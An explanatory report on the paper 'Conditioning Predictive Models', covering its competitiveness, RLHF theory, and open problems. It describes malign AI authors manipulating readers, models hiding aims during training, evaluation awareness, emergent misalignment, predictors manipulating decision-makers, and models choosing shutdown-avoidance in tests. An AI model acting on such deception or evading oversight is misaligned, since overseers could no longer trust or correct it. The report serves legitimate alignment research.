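# Competitiveness, deployment strategy and open problems in "Conditioning Predictive Models"

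## What conditioning a predictive model means

Conditioning a predictive model is a proposed way of using a large language model to do useful work, above all research on AI safety. The model predicts what people would write in circumstances its users have carefully chosen, and the users read the prediction. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) detailed the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and judged it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from such models. Much of the paper covers ways the approach could go fatally wrong.

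The five authors, in order of contribution, are Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton. Jermyn came to the subject from astrophysics. According to the Simons Foundation's profile *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D.*, he earned a doctorate at Cambridge and studied stellar evolution at the Flatiron Institute for three years, until 2022, before turning to independent research on AI safety. By March 2025 he was posting interpretability research from the AI company Anthropic, according to the LessWrong archive of *Adam Jermyn*.

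The joint paper followed posts that Jermyn wrote alone in 2022. The first, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), took up a question from Hubinger: if a language model stays accurate whatever it is told to assume, and a prompt makes it simulate a helpful-looking researcher called Alice, could other assumptions reveal whether Alice is deceptive? Jermyn published follow-ups that July and August. The idea is a little older than the posts, since *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) credits the strategy to Janus, a writer known for describing language models as simulators.

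Hubinger and colleagues also released the paper in February 2023 as a series of seven posts. This report covers the third post, on whether the approach can compete; the fifth, on other training methods; the sixth, on deployment; and the seventh, on open problems. It also covers a passage on RLHF from the fourth. All of these rely on ideas from the first two posts, so this report explains those ideas first.

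### Prediction and its cameras

In pre-training, developers train a language model to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss is −log p, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. Fine-tuning then trains the same model to behave as developers want, such as by answering a question instead of continuing it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning that trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

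"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats a pre-trained model as a predictive model, which outputs its best estimate of what some source of data will show. Hubinger and colleagues call that source the model's "camera". For a language model, the camera is a long pipeline. Things happen, people write about some of them on the internet, a scraper collects some of the writing, a filter discards part of that, and software cuts the rest into tokens. To predict those tokens, a model needs some representation of the world at the start of the pipeline. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so Hubinger and colleagues reject the view that a large model simulates only the author of a text. They expect it to model the author's surroundings in fine detail and more distant things coarsely.

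A conditional is the set of circumstances that the model's predictions assume. It is usually supplied through a prompt, which the model treats as text that exists somewhere in its data, and from which it samples a likely continuation. Fine-tuning may also supply conditionals. "Conditioning Predictive Models" uses the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the hypothesis that RLHF does this, leaving the model a predictor under one particular conditional.

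Conditioning on an event affects inferences about the past as well as the future. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Similarly, a prompt that reports a striking result changes what the model should infer about everything that led up to it, and most of the method's dangers come from these inferences.

Readers disputed how literally to take this picture. One commenter on the first of the seven posts called it extremely strong and probably untrue. A coauthor replied that the backward inference was a way of thinking about the model, and that nobody should expect to find it literally inside the network. A commenter on Jermyn's first post doubted that a model would simulate anything at all, pointing out that AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. This probably matters little for short-range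 predictions, because a shortcut is good enough if its outputs vary with the stated circumstances as a good forecast would. It matters more for the distant and peculiar worlds that some versions of the proposal call for, because no data exist from which a model could have learned the shortcut.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of finding out what a predictor has inferred about the world when its output shows only what its cameras will record. If a thief is going to take a diamond and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, an accurate prediction of the footage still shows a diamond. "Conditioning Predictive Models" assumes that nobody has solved this problem, so users can condition only on observations ("the news reports a ban"), not directly on facts ("there is a ban").

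### Asking for an alignment paper

A user might want a paper that solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The user types only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and states no circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues tried this prompt on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with RLHF. The continuation began with a statement that no single solution existed, followed by generalities about defining a system's goals.

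That is quite a good prediction, since a document with such a title, written around 2023, would very likely have contained no solution. When the authors put "ARC Technical Report" (for the Alignment Research Center) before the title, the continuation announced a full solution and outlined the report to come, but still didn't contain a solution. The authors could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only its prediction of a document that makes large claims.

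Another approach is to put a future date in the prompt, since an alignment paper from 2050 should draw on decades of further work. However, GPT-3.5 seemed not to treat such dates as real and kept writing as if it were the present. The related model text-davinci-002 often labeled newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The results were noisy, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. "Conditioning Predictive Models" concludes only tentatively that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. It suggests that developers could probably fix the problem, for example by training on text labeled with its true date and web address, so that a later prompt can specify a future date on a known site.

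A model that does predict 2050 creates a worse problem, because AI systems may be writing the alignment papers by then. So the user adds a halt in AI development to the prompt. In an extreme version written by Jermyn, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in the year 2000, makes any chip with more than 10,000 transistors a controlled substance, and spends 2% of its income on alignment. After two thousand years of this, researchers produce a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, others spend a century checking its proofs, and the prompt ends where the textbook begins.

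"Conditioning Predictive Models" lists more familiar events that could slow or halt AI development: a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in supply chains, a long slump in AI research, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. The events need not be desirable, as long as they slow AI down and are reasonably probable according to the model.

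### Why the predicted author should be human

Hubinger and colleagues think that articles written by humans, including rather unusual humans, are fairly safe to read. They do not think the same of articles written by AI systems, because some of those systems may be malign, meaning that they have harmful aims. A predictive model reproduces what the most likely author would have written, whether that author is a human or an AI system.

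As AI improves, the most likely author of excellent work shifts from a human to an AI. "Conditioning Predictive Models" compares an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 with one in 2022. The first must have been played by great human players, the second almost certainly by a computer. The paper also describes an early sign of this shift in text. Given the heading "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 produced a bland article that ended with a line attributing it to an AI writer. Fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to write that line, so the example is only suggestive.

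In the alignment paper example, if we condition on a full solution appearing within a year, one explanation is that human researchers made astonishingly fast progress. Another is that a malign AI wrote the "solution" to manipulate whoever reads it, including people who query predictive models. If the model gives the second explanation more weight, it will output its best guess at the manipulative paper. Even an inexact guess from a model that isn't superintelligent could do harm, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. This can happen even if the training data contains no malign AI, as long as the model can represent the possibility of one.

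The danger grows as the conditional becomes less likely, and Bayes' rule shows how fast. Let m be the probability, according to the model, that a malign superintelligence already exists, and let q be the probability of the stated observations if none does. The authors assume that such a system could fake any observation it liked, so that the observations have a probability of about one if it exists. Then:

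P(malign AI, given the observations) = m / (m + (1 − m)q)

Suppose m is one in a thousand. If a conditional's chance of coming true, q, is one in ten, the probability of a malign author is about 1%. If q is one in a hundred thousand, that probability is about 99%. It is about 50% when q equals m. "Conditioning Predictive Models" therefore treats m as a floor and considers any conditional less likely than that unsafe, however reassuring its content.

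Jermyn's two-thousand-year ban does poorly on this test. If a model's training data extends past 2000, the data shows that no such ban took place, and the model may assign a higher probability to the prompt being forgery or fiction than to it being history. One commenter on Jermyn's post raised a similar worry about a world that outlaws simulations. The commenter suggested that the most likely explanation for such an odd world is that a deceptive AI took over some years earlier and is staging it. The commenter wanted to use only worlds that are fairly probable given the present one, and the joint paper takes a similar position.

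The user has few good dates to choose from, because a brilliant paper is improbable next year and a paper from 2050 may have an AI author. A halt helps with the second problem only as long as it is believable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting the research into many short pieces and predicting each under its own mild conditional. The predictions have to run in parallel, because feeding one run's output into the next amounts to conditioning on years of research appearing overnight. The risk still accumulates across runs, so if each run independently has a probability p of sampling a malign author, the user should expect to meet one after about 1/p runs.

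*Conditioning Predictive Models* acknowledges that without some such countermeasure the method achieves nothing, because predicting the future would be safe only if the future was already going to be safe. Some of the same group had earlier seemed less worried. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) put the current risk of a manipulative simulation very low and argued for accepting a little more of it to reduce larger risks, such as running out of time. That may well have been right for the models of 2022, but it could not stay right indefinitely, because m rises as AI advances and is likely to be high already by the time a model is good enough to write the alignment paper.

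Two further hazards can arise without a malign author. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps to make itself true, as when a forecast that a share price will fall prompts the selling that lowers it. A model that takes account of this effect could favour predictions that make the world easier to predict, whether or not they make it better to live in. Hubinger and colleagues think the remedy is probably to predict worlds with no powerful AI in them, because even a model whose output goes unread may be entangled with other predictors that try to anticipate it.

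Anthropic capture occurs when the model comes to believe that its data come from a simulation, so that whoever runs the simulation, possibly a future malign AI, can steer its predictions. Conditionals are almost no help, since anything a user specifies could also happen inside the simulation. "Conditioning Predictive Models" instead suggests changes in training and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

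### The max-human level

Restricting the predicted authors to humans also limits what one can ask for. The limit, which Hubinger and colleagues call "max human", is the most that any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This is well above what a typical researcher produces but far below Jermyn's two millennia of uninterrupted research. If one asks for more, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author, because no human could have produced the result.

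Even below the limit, "Conditioning Predictive Models" advises against asking for work that exceeds the model's own ability. Such a request makes an AI author more probable and gains nothing, because the model could not produce the work anyway. The proposed check is to order conditionals from more to less likely, measure the quality of the output at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. For the alignment paper, this means not asking for a full solution until the model is capable of one.

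"Conditioning Predictive Models" says that none of its techniques scales to arbitrarily strong capabilities, and that indefinitely scalable alignment does not seem possible with this approach. The hope is that the first models powerful enough to transform the world will have abilities below the max-human level, and that people can use them to help align stronger models. Until then, the approach has to be competitive with alternatives in both how easily developers can implement it and what the resulting system can do.

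## Arguments about whether the approach can compete

A safe method does little to reduce overall risk if developers can get the same results more easily without it. The disadvantage of using the safe method is called its alignment tax, which Hubinger and colleagues assess in two ways. Implementation competitiveness concerns how hard the model is to get. An approach fails on this measure if it needs far more computing power or data than its rivals. Performance competitiveness concerns what the model can do once built.

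### Building on existing predictors

The implementation argument starts from the state of AI in early 2023, when the most capable general models were large language models, which seemed to be well described as predictors. Developers spent the vast majority of their training compute on pre-training, and the authors guessed that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities a model already has instead of adding new ones.

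According to "Conditioning Predictive Models", a fine-tuned model could still be a predictor, now working under a particular conditional. Careful conditioning would then be only a variation on what developers already do. But fine-tuning could instead turn the model into something other than a predictor. To use the approach, developers would then have to stop or substantially change their fine-tuning, and none of the proposed safety measures would apply to the models they already had. Hubinger and colleagues did not know which kind of model RLHF produces.

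Even if the model is still a predictor, there is some overhead. Building a model that never predicts AI systems is harder than building one that sometimes does, and users can no longer type whatever they like. "Conditioning Predictive Models" expresses the hope that this overhead will be small, because conditioning a model to predict a human researcher may be simpler than conditioning it to be a helpful, harmless and honest agent, which companies were already training models to be. The paper also cites a proof of concept in which GPT-2-style models forecast world events, though much less accurately than pooled human experts.

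The approach may also require extra work to inspect a model's internals and confirm that it is a predictor. "Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that every safe approach to language models would need the same tools, so the inspection doesn't put this one at a disadvantage. That holds among safe approaches, but a developer that skips the inspection avoids the extra work.

### Where the compute goes now

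The premise about compute was reasonable when the paper came out. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. Since late 2024, developers have put increasing compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. RL's share was small at first, according to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*.

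By 2025 this had changed how OpenAI built its main models. The o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their pre-trained base, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* credits 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, extra compute brought better returns in post-training than in pre-training, but OpenAI could not yet scale post-training enough to match GPT-4.5's total.

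Cursor, which makes coding tools, has disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute in RL than its base model had used in pre-training, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied, a vendor, presents this as the norm at leading labs, but one product is weak evidence for that. RL's share of compute at OpenAI or Anthropic could still be under half. But it is no longer safe to assume that the vast majority of compute goes into pre-training.

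The premise mattered as a sign that a model's abilities come from learning to predict. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still thinks they mostly do. His post *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes AI methods as largely ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. It also gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models on data kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

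The same figures suggest that a developer would lose a lot by giving up RL. OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, therefore credits nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

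GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gaps are approximate because the evaluations used different settings. They are still consistent with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the RL stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

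The implementation argument therefore depends much more than it did in 2023 on the assumption that RL is a way of supplying conditionals. Under that assumption, the growth of RL does very little to make the approach less competitive. But if RL turns predictors into something else, a developer who avoids it gives up most of what OpenAI gained between 2023 and late 2025. Redoing post-training in a safer way would also be expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the resources needed for complete post-training at the frontier are putting it out of reach, much as happened with pre-training around the start of 2023.

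### Predicting only humans

Hubinger and colleagues simplify the performance question by assuming that language models will be the first powerful AI systems. Under that assumption, the approach is competitive if careful conditioning can elicit any capability that other ways of using a language model can. But careful conditioning restricts how people may use the model in four ways, and each could reduce performance.

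The first is that the model may predict humans, including augmented ones, but never AI systems. "Conditioning Predictive Models" calls this the main way its performance argument could fail, because it would cap results at the max-human level, but does not consider the cap necessarily fatal.

Overfeed.news reported that one of OpenAI's models has begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, which makes the field a hard test of whether AI systems are still below the cap. Whether any of those results exceeds the cap is a matter of inference, because the max-human level assumes ideal conditions and the ordinary record of research does not show what people would achieve under them.

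AI may have passed the cap in parts of mathematics, but a groundbreaking result does not by itself show that. A result can be groundbreaking because it is new, and a strong group of mathematicians with five free years might have found it too. Solving a problem that had defeated many good mathematicians for decades would be stronger evidence, though those mathematicians would not have had ideal conditions either.

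The method has a problem in mathematics even if the cap still holds. An AI system may now be the most likely author of a startling new proof, as with excellent chess, even if a group of humans could have written it. A user who wants human mathematics would have to specify a world without such systems, and that condition becomes less believable as the systems become more common.

None of this settles the question for alignment research, which is the main use that "Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes. A proof from an unknown author is also unusually safe to receive, because a computer can check it line by line. No comparable check exists for a plan to align a superintelligence, so it matters much more who the predicted author is.

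### Assistants that claim to be human

If a user asks whether it is human, a model that predicts a helpful human's replies will answer yes, which is false even though it accurately predicts what the human would say. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could confuse users, and noted that the EU AI Act, then a proposal, might ban AI systems from impersonating people without disclosing that they are AI. Assistants were becoming a major use of language models, so an approach that could not provide them would have an important gap.

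"Conditioning Predictive Models" suggests predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, although this makes it more likely that the predicted human knows about the prediction. Alternatively, one model could predict a human's answer and a second could predict a human rewriting that answer as though an AI had given it. Either method may need a conditional so unusual that an AI author becomes more likely, which would defeat the method's purpose. The paper nevertheless expresses hope that a safe version exists.

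A worse possibility, mentioned in a footnote, is that the trained model is an agent rather than a predictor. Training it to claim to be human would then teach it to lie about itself, and could leave it less aligned than ordinary training would.

### Doing without agents

The approach also rules out turning the language model into an agent with its own goals. The obvious advantage of agents is that they can plan over long periods. People can too, so below the max-human level, a user can get such plans by having the model predict people who make them.

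A subtler advantage of agents is that they might direct their computation to where it is most useful, while a predictor imitating a competent planner might waste its computation and do worse than the planner would. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem far from fatal, because any good predictor has to set priorities too. A model that forecasts tomorrow's posts on a web forum cannot simulate the whole world in equal detail, so it must work out which parts matter. However, the predictor then contains an optimization process of its own, whose objective also needs to be right.

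A predictive model also spends some of its capacity on details that lower its loss but don't help with hard problems, such as which synonym a writer will choose or how they will format a heading. "Conditioning Predictive Models" argues that this waste should shrink with scale, since small details are easier to learn than large ones and the gains from learning them run out sooner. Users can reduce it further with a conditional that fixes the format and tone, leaving more of the model's capacity for the substance.

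These replies cover planning and attention inside the model. None compares a finished predictor with a finished agent on any task, so the claim that the two could perform equally well up to the max-human level remained a forecast.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. In a predictive model, these steps make it more likely that the predicted author is a good reasoner. They also split one difficult prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation. Hubinger and colleagues thought any competitive use of a predictive model would very probably need chain of thought.

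Neither benefit requires the reasoner to be an AI. The conditional has to specify a human, for the same reason as in any other request for excellent work.

People and models are good at different things. If a mathematician breaks a proof into steps that are easy for a mathematician, some of those steps might be very hard for the model. An AI system that chose its own steps could favor those it does well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this difficulty "overall a serious problem", stronger language than it uses about assistants or agents.

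"Conditioning Predictive Models" offers two partial solutions. A user could ask for a human whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but such a person sounds a lot like an AI, and the model may conclude that the author is one. Alternatively, the user could ask for a human who has been explicitly told to divide the problem to suit an AI. That keeps the author human but implies that AI systems exist in the predicted world, which may be nearly as dangerous as predicting an AI author.

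Developers have since turned to using RL to train models to write long chains of thought, rewarding correct answers instead of resemblance to human working. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this has probably sped up general AI progress, and describes models that keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever used in training. A model trained this way can learn to divide problems in whatever way works best, which predicting a human prevents. Some of the gain surely comes from reasoning for longer, and Tillman's evidence does not separate that from the effect of dividing problems differently. Still, the worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* looks better founded now than it did in 2023.

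### Three other training methods

One test of careful conditioning is whether it can compete with the most powerful systems, and another is whether it improves on other methods that aim for safety. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare it with several such methods. Three of these methods try to control whose work the model produces or how good that work is.

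Imitation learning trains a model directly on what particular people do. It has much the same safety advantage as a predictive model, since its outputs copy safe humans, but there is no reason to expect it to exceed the people it copies. A predictive model may be able to, because it can predict people who do not exist yet, such as a researcher with ten more years of progress to draw on. Because the two methods can share the same data and training loss, the predictive model's supposed advantage depends entirely on it having learned how the world produces text, not just how certain people write.

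A decision transformer is a model that predicts the reward its output will get and then produces the output. A user can therefore specify a reward and get work of matching quality. If the rewards in training ran from 0 to 10, asking for 8 gets good work that the model can produce, without the extra danger of asking for more than it can do. Hubinger and colleagues see this control as the main attraction because it lets users stay close to the limit of the model's ability.

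The same control makes it easy to ask for a reward of 50, which is more than any output earned in training, so the model has to guess what sort of author could have earned it. "Conditioning Predictive Models" therefore considers decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary RL when used carelessly. Developers can train them by supervised learning, without RL updates, but this does not guarantee safety if the training data differ greatly from the pre-training data.

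Imitative amplification tries to exceed what a single person can do by combining many answers. A human divides a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer them, and the human combines those answers into one. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.

Amplifying a predictive model means training it on AI output, which makes it more likely to predict AI systems in general and itself in particular. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to avoid this by having the model predict where the amplification process will end up. This should be no worse than running the process to the end, and it might be faster.

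The argument fails if the model predicts anything else. If one version predicts a malign AI that is pretending to take part, later versions predicting the outcome will include that AI in their predictions, which may corrupt the whole process. Early predictions can also change the outcome. If every smaller question were strictly simpler than the one it came from, the process would in theory have a single end point. But people do not always divide questions so cleanly, and training stops after a finite number of rounds, so several end points are possible. Early versions of the model might then determine which one the process reaches, perhaps by favoring whichever makes the world easiest to predict. "Conditioning Predictive Models" was pessimistic overall about combining amplification with predictive models, though it did not rule it out.

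### The exchange between Greenblatt and Hudson

In a 2024 online exchange with Rubi Hudson, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether careful conditioning could beat even plain RLHF. He argued that any advantage would have to come from knowing exactly which conditional the model is using, and that users rarely know this because they can't tell from a prompt what circumstances the model infers. Users who keep rewriting prompts until the results improve are selecting outputs they like without understanding why they got them, much as they would with RL. Greenblatt thought it quite unlikely that conditionals people can understand would compete with RL or supervised fine-tuning.

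Greenblatt also expected that models would need to know, at least to some extent, that they are AIs. This suggests that the problem of assistants claiming to be human involves more than labeling. A model might also notice that it is an AI and perform only at the level of GPT-3.5, presumably because the AI-written text in its training data is no better than that.

The last objection was about timing. Suppose that GPT-6, which did not exist then, could make safety research ten times faster if developers drew out its full abilities, but that careful conditioning could not achieve the same speedup until GPT-8. Developers would have to agree to leave GPT-6's full abilities unused and wait for GPT-8, which would be smarter and therefore much riskier. Greenblatt thought this made the situation worse even if competing developers could keep to such an agreement.

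Hudson mostly accepted the criticisms as they applied to the language models of the day and agreed that larger models are much riskier, but expected larger models to come anyway. They would bring problems that existing models did not show, such as predicting faked observations or influencing the events they predict. RLHF would also become riskier, because more capable models are more likely to behave well in training while hiding other aims. Hudson wanted to address the dangers of predictive models whatever people used them for, and success would make it possible to use them to reduce existential risk.

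That is a good reason to study predictive models, but Greenblatt's comparison still largely holds. When the larger model arrives, developers can use RL on it too, and advocates of careful conditioning still have to show that it gets comparable work out of the same model. In 2024, Hudson also described a less demanding use, in which people write their own plans and the model forecasts the results. This would be useful as soon as the forecasts beat human ones, well before a model could predict years of future research. Greenblatt saw some value in a narrower idea, that models may generalize somewhat like conditioned predictors even after RL, and that developers might make training safer by taking this into account.

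## Theory and experiments on RLHF and the authors' open problems

The safety case for using a model after RLHF depends on the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which says that the model is still a predictor. If the hypothesis is true, developers can pick a conditional they consider safe, design a reward that selects it, and take the same precautions as they would with a prompt. If RLHF instead produces an agent with a goal, Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect that a different conditional would stop the agent from pursuing that goal, which it might do by deceiving its developers.

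"Conditioning Predictive Models" calls the hypothesis plausible but describes two ways it could fail. First, to predict a helpful person, a model needs some machinery for working out how people pursue goals. RLHF could keep that machinery, discard the rest of the simulated person, and use the machinery directly to choose outputs. Mixing pre-training data into RLHF should help with this problem, because the model then still has to predict text in general. Second, a prompt supplies the conditional as input, but RLHF has to store it in the model's weights. A full description of the right sort of helpful assistant may take up more room there than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what will earn reward, so RLHF could produce the latter instead.

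The hypothesis also matters to developers who do not want a predictor. If RLHF always produces one, they may have no current way to build anything else, and careful conditioning could be the only workable approach.

### RLHF as a Bayesian update

The main theoretical support for the hypothesis comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They start with RL that has no KL penalty. The optimal model then puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A KL penalty of strength b changes the objective to

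E[r(x)] − b · KL(p, p0)

Here p0 is the pre-trained model, p is the model in training, r(x) is the reward for text x, and KL(p, p0) measures how far p has moved from p0. The optimal model is

p\*(x) = p0(x) · exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To prove this, solve the second formula for r(x) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes b · log Z − b · KL(p, p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still relies on this proof in work on training agents.

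The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a model can write only three texts, with pre-trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1. At b = 1, the probabilities become about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. At b = 0.25, they become about 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32, the same as if the model had updated on the b = 1 evidence four times. The second text remains twice as likely as the third because their rewards are equal.

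One reader of the fifth post suspected that developers use much weaker penalties than a normal update would need, as if the model had seen each training example 50 times. This is still an update under the formula, but the prior has little influence except on the choice between texts with nearly equal rewards.

The formula also describes only the end point of ideal training. Real training stops earlier, and the network may be unable to represent the optimum. Developers often leave out the explicit penalty and stop once the model has moved a set distance from the pre-trained model. Hubinger and colleagues did not think the formal result covered this, but they cited experiments by Gao and others in which an explicit penalty made little practical difference. The penalty raised the measured reward at a given distance but not the true reward. Korbak and colleagues note that their theory does not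 explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a fine-tuned model settles on a few high-reward outputs and neglects others that are just as good. In the example above, a model that wrote the second text 95% of the time and the third 1% of the time would have collapsed, since a Bayesian update keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues took mode collapse as a sign that RLHF models might depart from the ideal in other, more dangerous ways. They also thought it could help a model predict humans, because pre-trained models spread their probability so widely that they sometimes write things no human would.

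In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared RLHF models with the Llama 2 and OLMo base models they came from. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting text from nine collections, including chat data of the kind used to train assistants. When they sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses on average. Li and colleagues suggest that these repeated phrases serve as an outline, and that any system acting toward a goal has to make its future behavior predictable.

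"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposed a test for this situation. If a little extra training restores an RLHF model's ability to predict, the pre-trained distribution has probably survived in the model. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each text collection, and the RLHF models still predicted worse. This counts against the strict form of the hypothesis, at least for models of that generation. However, it shows only that recovery is not trivial, and more training might have closed the gap.

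### Which conditional a reward selects

Even if RLHF performed a perfect Bayesian update, developers would be unsure what they had conditioned on. The condition is clear when the reward is 1 for a picture with a cat in it and 0 otherwise. But a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and the two may behave identically throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking people how likely an output is to have the desired property, then using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At b = 1, the formula then reduces to ordinary conditioning on the property. They also recommend bounded rewards, which limit how far the model can move from its prior.

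Later fine-tuning experiments gave an example of this ambiguity. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain both results by asking what sort of character would respond to each request that way. Someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, but adding them on request is following instructions.

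One would expect this pattern under the hypothesis, although these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which also used supervised fine-tuning, found that the rate at which a trained persona appears on the training topic often has a consistent statistical relationship to the rate at which it appears elsewhere. Developers may therefore be able to estimate how often a persona will appear outside the training topic, but they still need to know which persona they have trained.

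### The open problems

The seventh post lists many open questions, which fall into five groups:

- Is the model a predictor or an agent, and which kinds of fine-tuning keep it a predictor?
- When do models predict AI systems, including themselves, instead of humans?
- How do predictions change as the conditional becomes less likely?
- Can models forecast the real future, or do they only write fiction about it?
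- Can models tell when someone is training or testing them?

"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes testing how a model responds to unlikely conditionals by giving it part of an electromagnetism textbook, altered so that space has seven dimensions. The model might work out the correct physics, reproduce the original textbook or switch to science fiction. The paper also proposes comparing a conditional in which chip production falls with one in which all AIs spontaneously melt. The persona experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly vary what a model learns, not how improbable its prompt is, so they provide little evidence about how models respond to unlikely conditionals.

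Work on forecasting has made progress on a related problem, the incentive to influence the events being predicted. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) considers a decision-maker who wants a certain outcome and asks a predictor about two actions. The first produces the outcome half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the predictor's expected score is about −0.69. If it understates the first action's chances enough that the decision-maker takes the second, its expected score rises to about −0.56, because the second action's result is easier to predict.

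Hudson's solution is to have at least two predictors compete and to subtract the average score of its rivals from each one's score. Steering the decision-maker toward a more predictable action then helps every predictor equally, so none gains an advantage. Hudson proved that with a suitable decision rule the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, assuming all predictors know the true probabilities. Training in a toy environment also removed manipulative behavior that a model had already learned. The result addresses one danger of using language models to forecast distant events, but it does not show whether they can make such forecasts.

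There is more direct evidence on awareness of testing. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluation. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its audits of models in simulated deployments found signs of such awareness in some runs, and that it could not rule out subtler forms in the others. Such awareness is a problem for careful conditioning as well as for testing, because the method works only if the model treats an invented prompt as a genuine document.

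### Predicting well-behaved AI systems

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues advised against asking a model to predict AI systems at all. Developers have since built assistants that present themselves as AIs, and these assistants seem to draw on both human and AI characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's response with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training encouraged that goal.

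Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much such characters depend on the text about AI in a model's training data. They pre-trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in this text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

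The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was tempting because it would serve many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effects would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

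| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
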